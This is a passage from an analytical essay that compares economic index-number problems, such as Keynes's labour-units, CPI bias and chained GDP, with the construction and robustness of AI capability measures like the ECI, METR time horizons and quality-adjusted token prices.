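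Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different thresholds. With only 96 configurations, a second pattern must be fairly strong to count in the structural test, while a much weaker one can improve a forecast by a few hundredths. For example, two models may have the same average, but one is better with long documents and the other is better at physics. If the first kind of model tends to do slightly better at banking tasks, a forecaster should use that difference, even though it is far too weak to count as a separate ability. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test it passed.

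The gain is less certain than its interval implies. It appears with linear methods, which fitted best, but reverses with two methods based on decision trees, where the three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. It is also not specific to economic work, since the eight other benchmarks gained slightly more, 0.048 on average. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three were always among the predictors. A stricter pragmatist would add that the test uses benchmarks to predict other benchmarks on the same leaderboard.

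### Office tasks that an index misjudged

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine jobs such as finding text in files, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Roig randomised the details so that no model could have memorised the answers, then compared the results with the Artificial Analysis index of the time, which combined ten benchmarks.

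The index ranked the best and worst models correctly. But it placed Claude 3.5 Haiku second from the bottom, based on an estimated score, and that model completed 76% of the office tasks, more than any other except the best one. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B also did much better than their index scores predicted. Roig concluded that the index was an unreliable guide to this kind of work.

That seems a little harsh. For the 24 models in both of Roig's tables, the rank correlation is about 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, it is about 0.86. The index therefore put most models in roughly the right order but got a few badly wrong, and a buyer can't tell in advance which those will be. Roig also works for Kamiwaza, which makes the office benchmark, and the benchmark tests models on simulated office work, not real jobs.

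### Pensions tied to a disputed index

An index can also be useful as a rule for setting payments. The US Congress used to raise Social Security pensions by separate votes, but since 1975 they have risen automatically with a consumer price index. Pensioners and the Treasury both know how each year's increase will be set, without having to agree on a theory of the cost of living.

Economists disagreed about it. In December 1996 the Boskin Commission, five economists appointed by the Senate Finance Committee and led by Michael Boskin of Stanford, reported that the index was rising about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the true cost of living, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The total consisted of 0.6 points for new products and better quality, 0.4 for shoppers switching to cheaper goods, and 0.1 for the spread of discount stores. If the commission was right, a pension that followed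 the index for twenty years would then buy about 24% more than at the start, or between 17% and 37% more across that range.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, disputed parts of this, especially the figure for quality, which relied heavily on the commission's judgement. Older Americans spend more of their money on health care, and an experimental index for people aged 62 and over has risen slightly faster than the official one over the long run. The official index may therefore miss some of the inflation that pensioners face, which would offset part of the error for them.

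The Bureau changed some of its formulas in 1999 to account for consumers switching between similar goods, and in 2002 it began to publish a second, chained index that uses Törnqvist's formula. Income-tax brackets have followed the chained index since 2018, but Congress left the pension rule alone, so pensions still follow the older index. American law therefore uses two measures of inflation, and both rules work in the sense that everyone can apply them.

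This is a success for the pragmatist, but it is not evidence that the index is accurate, since a pension tied to the price of gold would be just as definite. The commission's 1.1 points also differ from a forecasting error, because a forecast can later be checked against what happened, while nobody will ever observe the true cost of living. To call the index wrong, the commission needed a target, and it took one from the cost-of-living theory that Konüs began. So a pragmatist who promises a stated error may still need an index theorist to say what the error is measured from.

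### Rank and size

Critics can accept all these predictions and still object that they may show only that the index ranks things correctly. Ho and colleagues' scores run from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5. Replacing every score C with eᶜ leaves the ranking unchanged. For models spread evenly over that range, the old and new scores correlate at about 0.99, so a test on ten models could hardly show which set has the more linear relationship with the outcome being predicted. But the replacement changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, making the upper half of the original range almost twice as large as the lower half.

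Thomson faced the same choice. In 1848 he first proposed an absolute scale on which a unit of heat does the same amount of work for every degree it falls. This scale agreed with the air thermometer at 0 and 100, but 200 degrees on the air thermometer came out as about 180. Both scales put all temperatures in the same order, so ranking objects from cold to hot could not have decided between them. Thomson changed his definition after he accepted Joule's finding that heat and work can be converted into each other, and he called the new assumption "more convenient", as quoted in the NYU slides.

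The pragmatist can reply that many decisions, such as which of two models to buy, depend only on the order. Where the size of a difference matters, we can measure it in the outcome the index predicts. On Ho and colleagues' fitted line, an extra 0.1 units of capability goes with tasks about 45% longer. That claim is about hours of work, so METR can check it whether or not C is the right scale for capability itself.

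This reply is sound but limited, because each outcome may give the index a different scale. Equal steps in C could correspond to equal percentage increases in task length but very unequal increases in, for example, the money a firm saves. Temperature acquired meaningful intervals because a single scale made the laws of gases, engines and heat simple at the same time. The capability scores have so far shown a good linear fit with only one outcome, using data from about two dozen models.

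## Whether a proxy in homogeneous units can replace the aggregate

An index in countable units would need neither an arbitrary zero nor an arbitrary scale. Keynes sought this advantage by replacing total output with money and hours of labour. Researchers do something similar when they measure AI progress in hours of human work, dollars or arithmetic operations. Anyone can count these units, but what one hour or one dollar stands for may change from year to year, and Keynes's unit has this problem too.

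### Hours weighted by pay

The bakery's 12 ordinary hours at 50p and 2 master-baker hours at £1 came to 16 labour-units, because the master baker's hours counted double. Suppose the master baker's pay rises to £2 an hour and nothing else changes. Each of those hours now counts as four, so employment rises by 25%, to 12 + 8 = 20 labour-units, although everyone works the same hours and bakes the same bread. If the ordinary bakers' pay had risen to £1 instead, employment would have fallen from 16 to 14 labour-units.

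An ordinary hour is also only one possible unit. In master-baker hours, the old wage bill of £8 was 8 units at £1 an hour, and the new bill of £10 is 5 units at £2 an hour. The same pay rise therefore increases measured employment by 25% in ordinary hours and reduces it by 37.5% in master-baker hours.

Hours weighted by pay are therefore an index with price weights. An index with fixed weights must lie between the smallest and largest changes in its components, so it would show no change here. Keynes's measure can fall outside that range because it weights each year's hours by that year's pay. Fixing the pay ratio would solve that, but the result would then depend on which year's ratio was chosen. If ordinary hours fall from 12 to 9 and the master baker's rise from 2 to 3, employment falls by 6% at the old ratio of two to one (from 16 to 15) and rises by 5% at the new ratio of four to one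 (from 20 to 21).

Keynes maintains in *The Choice of Units* that his unit causes no difficulty unless relative pay is very unstable. If the master baker's pay had risen from 2 to 2.1 times the ordinary rate, measured employment would have risen only from 16 to 16.2 labour-units. An error of about 1% hardly matters in explaining a slump that puts a tenth of the workforce out of work. For larger shifts in pay, Keynes would suppose that the supply of labour and the aggregate supply function are liable to change rapidly. In the example, the function would now link the bakery's proceeds to 20 labour-units instead of 16. This is consistent, but a function that changes whenever relative pay does is not much help in predicting how firms will respond to demand.

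Keynes attributes differences between equally paid workers to the equipment, but this works only if firms always hire in the same order. Suppose one baker makes 10 loaves a shift, and a second, hired later at the same wage, makes 6. If the first baker leaves and the second stays, a shift at the same oven yields 6 loaves instead of 10, and by Keynes's method the equipment has become less suitable. This is close to the imaginary physical change he had criticized in Pigou.

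Hicks's composite commodity principle justifies the labour-unit only when relative wages are steady, so Magnani's complaint about Keynes's own lack of precision seems fair. Still, pay ratios between grades of labour probably change less over a few years than the relative prices of many goods. Keynes's replacement index therefore has steadier weights, which is a practical improvement, but he still relies on an index number.

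### When employment rises and output falls

Employment measured in perfectly homogeneous labour-units would still be only a proxy for output, and the relationship between the two could have any upward-sloping shape. We therefore can't infer percentage changes or differences in output from those in employment alone. Suppose the bakery's output is proportional to the square root of its employment, and 16 labour-units produce 7 loaves. Adding 9 labour-units raises employment by 56% but output by only 25%, or 1.75 loaves. Another 9 would add only about 1.5 loaves.

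The relationship between employment and output must also stay the same, and fixed equipment does not guarantee this. For example, the 16 labour-units might be divided between a modern bakery, where 12 units make 6 loaves, and an old one, where 4 units make 1 loaf. Customers then move from the modern bakery's district to the old one's. The modern bakery now uses 8 units to make 4 loaves, and the old one uses 10 units to make 2.5. Total employment has risen from 16 to 18, or 12.5%, while total output has fallen from 7 loaves to 6.5, or about 7%. The two moved in opposite directions even though the ovens did not change, and since there is only one product, the choice of weights cannot be the cause.

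With two products, we may be unable to tell whether the proxy has failed. In the earlier case where the bakery loses 3 labour-units and the lamp works gains 6, total employment rises by 10%. Suppose bread output falls from 7 loaves to 6 and lamp output rises from 20 to 23. At the old prices of £2 and 50p, total output falls by 2%, from £24 to £23.50. But the lamp works would be unlikely to spend £3 on extra labour to make 3 more lamps unless a lamp now sold for at least £1. If it sells for £1 and bread stays at £2, the old output is worth £34 and the new output £35, a rise of 3%. Checking the proxy against output therefore requires price weights, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

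### Human working hours

METR's time horizon expresses the ability of AI models in terms of how long tasks take people. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR hopes to measure roughly any model on roughly any task in this common unit.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI model, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours, and a fourth person who fails does not change it. The AI model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

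The next step is to fit a curve for the probability of success, *p*, on tasks that take people *t* minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

α depends on how able the model is, and β on how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is 1.386, so the horizon is about 26 minutes. The same curve predicts that the model will complete 24% of eight-hour tasks.

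A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. All attempts by one model at one task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on task length and chance.

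Since the horizon summarises results on unlike tasks, it needs weights. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. It would count 16 times as much if tasks were weighted equally, and the same if families were. Better results on long tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limitations. If such results moved the 50% horizon in the example from 128 to 150 minutes and flattened β from 0.6 to 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 22, although the model had not become worse at anything.

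GPT-4's estimated horizon is about 4 minutes, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide range to a shortage of very long tasks and to guesswork about how long people would need for them. METR has no usable timings for 29% of all the tasks, so it uses an expert's figure for those. Timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) introduced its enlarged task suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. From May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were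 unreliable.

METR's November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The amount of work done in an hour depends on the worker. METR's professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. METR therefore thinks that its times probably overstate what experts familiar with the work would need. If these insiders were five times faster at everything, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and comparisons between models would not change. But insiders have little advantage in looking up a simple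 fact and may have a large one in repairing a complicated system. Suppose insiders and outsiders both need 4 minutes for a short task, but a longer task takes outsiders 5 hours and insiders 1 hour. A model whose horizon grows from the first task to the second has improved by a factor of 75 on outsiders' times and 15 on insiders' times. The outsiders' times are more relevant to an employer who would otherwise hire a freelancer, and the insiders' times to one who would assign the job to an experienced colleague.

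Human time must also rise and fall with difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve relating the two. Overall, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models, but difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Like employment in Keynes's analysis, human time indicates the direction of a change but not its proportional size.

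Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates almost coincided with the time horizons from the standard method, and matched them better than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved curve did. The usual chart may therefore show a latent ability, similar in kind to the ECI, on an axis labelled in hours. Outside software, hours may not be a suitable label at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human time only weakly predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

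Some work is hard to place on the scale because no program can grade it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation with measurements that each company made by its own methods. But if they are even approximately right, an hour of METR's tasks is very different from an hour of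 work at an AI company.

### Money and the price of a given quality

Money has a definite unit and a true zero. Developers who use AI models through a programming interface usually pay by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. But tokens from a strong model and a weak one are different goods. If a firm spends $1,000 on tokens in each of two years, the bills do not show whether it got more for its money in the second year.

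To answer that, economists need a price index that holds quality constant. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month, so it includes a new product only from its second month. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, and then measures how the price of a given quality changes:

ln p = a + bθ + δₜ

Here *p* is the price of a model's tokens, θ is the model's capability, *b* is the increase in log price per unit of capability, and δₜ is the effect of month *t*.

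Suppose that in January model A has a capability of 1 and costs $2 per million tokens, while model B has a capability of 2 and costs $4. A unit of capability doubles the price, so *b* is ln 2, or 0.693. By December both models still cost the same, but a new model C, with a capability of 3, sells for $4. On January's pattern C would have cost $8. A matched-model index shows no change. For the hedonic index, if *b* stays the same, the change in δ is the change in the average log price minus *b* times the change in average capability:

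0.116 − 0.693 × 0.5 ≈ −0.231

That is a fall of 21% in the price of a given capability, even though the average price of the models on sale has risen. If a different set of benchmarks had put C's capability at 2.5, C would still be the best of the three models, but the measured fall would be only 11%. The price index therefore needs meaningful distances between capability scores as well as a correct ranking.

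*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index of the quality-adjusted price per token from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The first version, from August 2026, reported that this price was falling by 0.73 a year in logs, or about 52%. But its August prices came from a different source than the earlier ones, and that change produced much of the month's apparent fall. The November version stops at July and gives 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. Matched-model methods give 0.07, or about 7%. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall comes from their higher estimated capability.

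Zhu then tested how much the result depends on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of these behaved differently for models released in different years, which may mean that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out the six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.998). But when Zhu treated the estimated scores as exact, the annual fall in price went from 0.89 to 0.38 in logs, or from 59% to 32%, because *b* roughly halved. Zhu's main method, which allows for errors in the scores, showed a smaller change, from 0.51 to 0.34. That change could be due to chance, and without the six benchmarks the fall itself is no longer statistically clear.

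Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a lower price per token does not necessarily mean cheaper work. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task as well, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) use a simpler adjustment in *Is Software Eating the World?*, dividing each model's token price by its ECI score. In their preliminary draft, the adjusted price falls by 38.5% a year and the unadjusted one by 24.5%. But the ECI's zero is arbitrary, so a price per ECI point has no definite meaning. If a model that scores 150 replaces one that scores 130 at the same token price, the price per point falls by 13%. Had Epoch AI set the zero 100 points higher, the models would score 50 and 30, and the price per point would fall by 40%. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because its month effects do not depend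 on the zero or unit of the capability scale. The draft's two trends are also hard to reconcile. The gap between them implies that ECI scores grew by about 23% a year, but the 8 to 15 points a year that the draft reports would be only 6% to 12% of a score of 130.

### Counting training operations

The third natural unit is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) and each token of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about

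6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Operations differ somewhat in numerical precision but are otherwise close to homogeneous. Developers can add them up across machines and training runs, and it is meaningful to say that one run used twice as many operations as another.

The figures above describe Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to compare with its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. The two models used nearly the same compute, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Gopher scored 60%. Chinchilla also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens. Those figures imply about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly 50% more than Chinchilla used.

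The training method has the same role here as equipment in Keynes's theory. When the method is fixed, more compute goes with more capability, as in the Llama families. When the method improves, a developer can get a better model from fewer operations. Bontadini and colleagues argue similarly that a price index of hardware alone would miss gains from model design and training data. Training compute also leaves out the operations a model uses to answer a question, and many recent models do better when they generate more reasoning before they answer.

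Researchers can account for better methods by calculating effective compute, the amount of compute older methods would need to reach the same performance, but this requires a measure of performance. If a new method matches the old one using a third of the operations on a coding test and a tenth on a mathematics test, its effective compute is three times its actual compute by the first test and ten times by the second.

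## Whether results survive a change of weights or contents

The new training method in the last example was worth a factor of three on one test and ten on the other, but it beat the old method on both. People who disagree about the right weights can recalculate an index with other weights, another formula or another list of components, and see which conclusions change.

### American growth in 1998

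Until 1996, official US real GDP valued every year's goods at the prices of one base year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) uses this method to calculate output growth in 1998 with four different base years.

| Prices used | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Most of the spread comes from computers. Since the mid-1980s BEA has adjusted computer prices for quality, and the adjusted prices fell enormously while computer output grew by about 60% a year in the late 1990s. Suppose computers make up 1% of output at current prices, their output grows by 60%, and everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 3.6%. At the prices of a year when computing cost ten times as much relative to other goods, computers make up 9% of the same output, and total output grows by 8.2%. At the prices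 of a year when computing cost a hundred times as much, they make up half, and total output grows by 31.6%.

The 37.4% is therefore arithmetically correct. It is how much the value of output would have grown if 1970 prices had still applied, although, as Whelan points out for 1992 prices, nobody would have bought so much computing at the old prices. The growth rate also depends on how finely goods are categorized. With 1992 prices, Whelan got 5.5%, while BEA, which used finer categories, got 6.6%.

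Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, explains the effect with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each, computer output grows by 10% a year, and orange output stays the same. At first-year prices, total output grows by 5% at the start, 7.2% after ten years and eventually almost 10%, as if the economy made no oranges. With chaining, growth stays at about 5%.

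For the real economy in 1998, the chained growth figure was just under 4%, and the choice of base year no longer affects it. Chaining also ended the predictable revisions that occurred when BEA moved the base year forward every five years. A move from 1990 to 1995 prices would have lowered measured growth in 1998 by two percentage points.

The drawback is that the components no longer add up to the total. BEA reports the gap as a residual, and it can be large. Whelan added up 24 categories of equipment investment in 1992 dollars and got 15% more than the official total for 1998 and 46% more for 1960. Economists who overlooked this gap drew false conclusions. Subtracting computers from real GDP suggests that the rest of the economy grew by 2.1% a year from 1996 to 1998, when the correct figure is 3.2%. Dividing real investment in information technology by real investment in all equipment suggests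 that its share rose from 7% in 1970 to 50% in 1998, but its share of the money spent rose from 22% to 34%. Jones notes that a "real share" calculated this way could one day exceed 100%.

One popular claim survived the correction. Whelan found that information technology accounted for 51% of growth in real equipment investment between 1960 and 1980, and 63% between 1980 and 1998.

New price data can move an index as much as new weights. To compare the output of different countries, statisticians convert it at purchasing power parities, the exchange rates at which the same goods would cost the same in each country. Until 2005 China had never taken part in the international price survey behind these rates, and its figures were based on an old comparison with American prices. The results of the 2005 survey, which the World Bank published in December 2007, showed that Chinese prices were higher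 than economists had assumed. The estimate of China's output in 2005 therefore fell by about 40%, from $8.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion. The next survey, for 2011, raised estimates of China's output by roughly a fifth. However, China had the world's second-largest economy in 2005 on both the old and the revised estimate.

### How an average treats a weak score

AI scores have no market prices, so whoever builds a composite must choose both the weights and the kind of average. Suppose one model scores 90, 90 and 10 on three tests, and another scores 55 on all three. The first model has the higher arithmetic mean (63.3 against 55) but the lower geometric mean (43.3 against 55), which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

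Both averages belong to a family with one parameter, *p*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, on which the first model scores only 24.5. The lower *p* is, the less a strong result can make up for a weak one. The two models tie when *p* is about 0.53.

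The appropriate average depends partly on how people will use the model. If the tests stand for three separate jobs, the first model will complete more of them. If they stand for three steps of one job, and each score is the chance of getting a step right, multiplying the scores shows that the first model finishes the job 8% of the time and the second 17%. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product.

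This choice makes a large difference to a well-known score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models in ten areas taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each area counts for 10% of the total, to reward breadth. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

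Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that nobody would call a system general if it entirely lacked an essential ability, whatever its average score. Fourati instead calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's starting figure, a point higher than the published one) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Both models end up much further from AGI, but the progress between them looks faster, because GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the arithmetic mean and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's measure.

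The stricter measure, the geometric mean, also depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, on a scale where full marks are 1. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%. It would be about 39% with a floor of one hundredth and 8% with a floor of one billionth. The floor is chosen rather than measured, so the 16% reflects that choice as much as it reflects GPT-5. If a future model raised the memory score alone from 0 to 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points and the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

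Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, as support for the 24%. Versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on it. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability have no common unit. The objection to a plain average is still a good one, because the claim that "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI" depends on letting strengths offset weaknesses.

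### Which benchmarks are on the list

Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark in two practically doubles its weight in their index. Plain averages show the same effect. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 50 on mathematics, while model B scores 60 and 75. B leads on average, 67.5 to 65. If someone divides the coding benchmark into two similar halves and counts each as a benchmark, A leads, 70 to 65.

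National accounts don't have this problem because they weight goods by spending. A statistician who lists white and brown bread separately divides the spending on bread between them, so their total weight stays the same. Benchmarks have no spending to use as weights. Ho and colleagues suggest using results for individual questions instead. That would make an arbitrary split harmless, but a benchmark like MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, could then count for far more than one with a few hundred.

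Ho and colleagues tested how much their index depends on the choice of benchmarks by randomly dropping some and refitting the index, 100 times. With all the benchmarks included, the best models improve by 0.55 units of capability a year. Across the random subsets, the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64. They also tested whether developers might be training for the benchmarks on which they publish results. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers publish results than on the others. That is about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate, and chance could easily explain the difference.

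These results are reassuring, but randomly omitting benchmarks mostly tests whether a few of them drive the trend. If the whole collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues suspect, most random selections from it will too.

### More than one kind of ability

A change of weights can reorder two models only if their strengths differ. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two weighted sums of benchmark scores account for most of the variation between models. The first was close to the ECI. The second was high for models good at coding but poor at images and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". A firm that mainly needs code should rank those models higher than the ECI does, and one that needs to process images should rank them lower.

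A single scale works even less well when people take the tests too. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. A Bayesian version of the ECI from August 2026 therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker, human or AI, instead of one. Because it is Bayesian, it can use prior assumptions and gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-answering tests.

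This model is much better than a single-ability version at predicting scores left out of the fitting. But the table of results is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. At first, repeated fitting runs found different sets of abilities. They agreed on the same four abilities only after the developers added the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even with these assumptions, runs of a three-ability version still disagreed.

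The final version still has two solutions that fit the scores equally well. In six runs out of ten, the best AI models have probably passed the average person on abstract puzzles and have just about caught up with a skilled generalist on agent tasks. In the other four, they are still below the average person on puzzles but will soon pass every human group on agent tasks. The two solutions hardly differ on scientific knowledge, where the best models are probably ahead of every human group, including committees of experts. The developers caution that the tests of this knowledge depend more on broad recall than on research skill.

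### A finding that depended on the index

Researchers who use an index to study something else can check their results by switching to another index. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this in *Frontier Lag*, a study of whether academic papers about AI test outdated models. From 112,303 search results, they selected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For the papers whose models have an ECI score, they calculated how far the best model each paper tested trailed the best one available at the time.

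The median paper was 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with Artificial Analysis's index and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The median gap was still positive and growing on both. The Arena result is the more valuable check because votes are a very different kind of evidence from marked answers.

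Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at papers that had tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, and the result depended on the index. The median shortfall was 12.63 points on the ECI and 112 on the Arena ratings, but zero on Artificial Analysis's index. They do not establish why. The two models may have tied because the index's scores were too coarse to separate them, or because the researchers had matched both to the same entry.

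This result was fragile anyway. The ECI gap had to be positive because the study counted a model as stronger only if its ECI score was higher. Nearly two-thirds of the 4,014 papers in this comparison involved a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their recorded release dates were 90 days apart, the most the rules allowed. Moving GPT-4's date back by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, reduces the median to 8.54.

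The direction of the main finding holds up, but its size is less certain. Most papers don't report when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Other assumed delays, from none to a full year, give median gaps between 3.8 and 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that reported a date and had a usable score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

### Claims that hold under every weighting

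A cautious analyst could make only claims that hold under any weights. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Its average is then at least as high under any weights, whether the mean is arithmetic, geometric or harmonic. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas, so changing the weights or the type of mean cannot reverse their order. But the size of GPT-5's lead does depend on the weights. It is 70 points if all the weight goes to reasoning, and zero if it all goes to long-term memory and speed, where the two models have the same scores.

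Dominance leaves most close comparisons undecided. If two models' results on different tests are unrelated, and there are no ties, the chance that one beats the other on all *n* tests is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% for two tests and 0.2% for ten. The chance is higher when results are positively correlated. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, it is 2/(n + 1), or 18% for ten tests and 5% for 38, the number of benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used. Adding a test can end one model's dominance but can't settle a comparison in which each model is already ahead on some test.

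In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a way to compare the total welfare of different people without settling on exact weights for each person. Suppose Rome burns while Nero enjoys playing his fiddle. We can conclude that the total welfare of Romans fell without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against everyone else's suffering, as long as we reject the extreme view that his pleasure outweighs all of it. Sen's method is to choose a range of acceptable weights, rank the alternatives under each set of weights in the range, and keep only the comparisons that hold under every set. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

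In the bread-and-lamp economy, output rose if a loaf is worth less than 10/3 lamps and fell if it is worth more. We can therefore conclude that output rose if all reasonable values for a loaf lie between one and three lamps, but we can't tell whether it rose or fell if they range from one to four. The model that scored 90, 90 and 10 has a higher arithmetic mean than the one that scored 55 on all three tests if the third test gets less than about 44% of the weight, and a higher geometric mean if that test gets less than about 22%. People who agree that the third test deserves at most a fifth of the weight can therefore rank the two models without agreeing on the exact weights or on which of these two averages to use.

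Someone using the method still has to judge which weights are reasonable. But they choose a range, which people may agree on more easily than a single set of weights, and the results show which disagreements affect the answer. The method also fits Keynes's view that some magnitudes can be compared and others cannot.

### Tasks as voters

Another way to avoid weighing points on one test against points on another is to use only the rankings. Each task is then like a voter and each model like a candidate, so results from the theory of elections apply. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings into an overall ranking can always satisfy three mild conditions. The first is dominance again: if all voters prefer one candidate to another, that candidate must rank above the other overall. The second is that no single voter may dictate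 the result. The third is that the order of two candidates must not depend on how voters rank any other candidate.

Leaderboards that use average ranks break the last condition. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now someone adds model C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads. Neither model has changed, and A still beats B on three tasks.

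Averaging the scores themselves avoids this, because a new model does not affect the scores of the others, but the result then depends on the units. If the third test in the earlier example awarded three times as many points for the same answers, the first model would score 90, 90 and 30, and the second 55, 55 and 165. The second model would then have the higher arithmetic mean, by 91.7 to 70. It would still have the higher geometric mean too, because the change multiplies both models' geometric means by the same factor.

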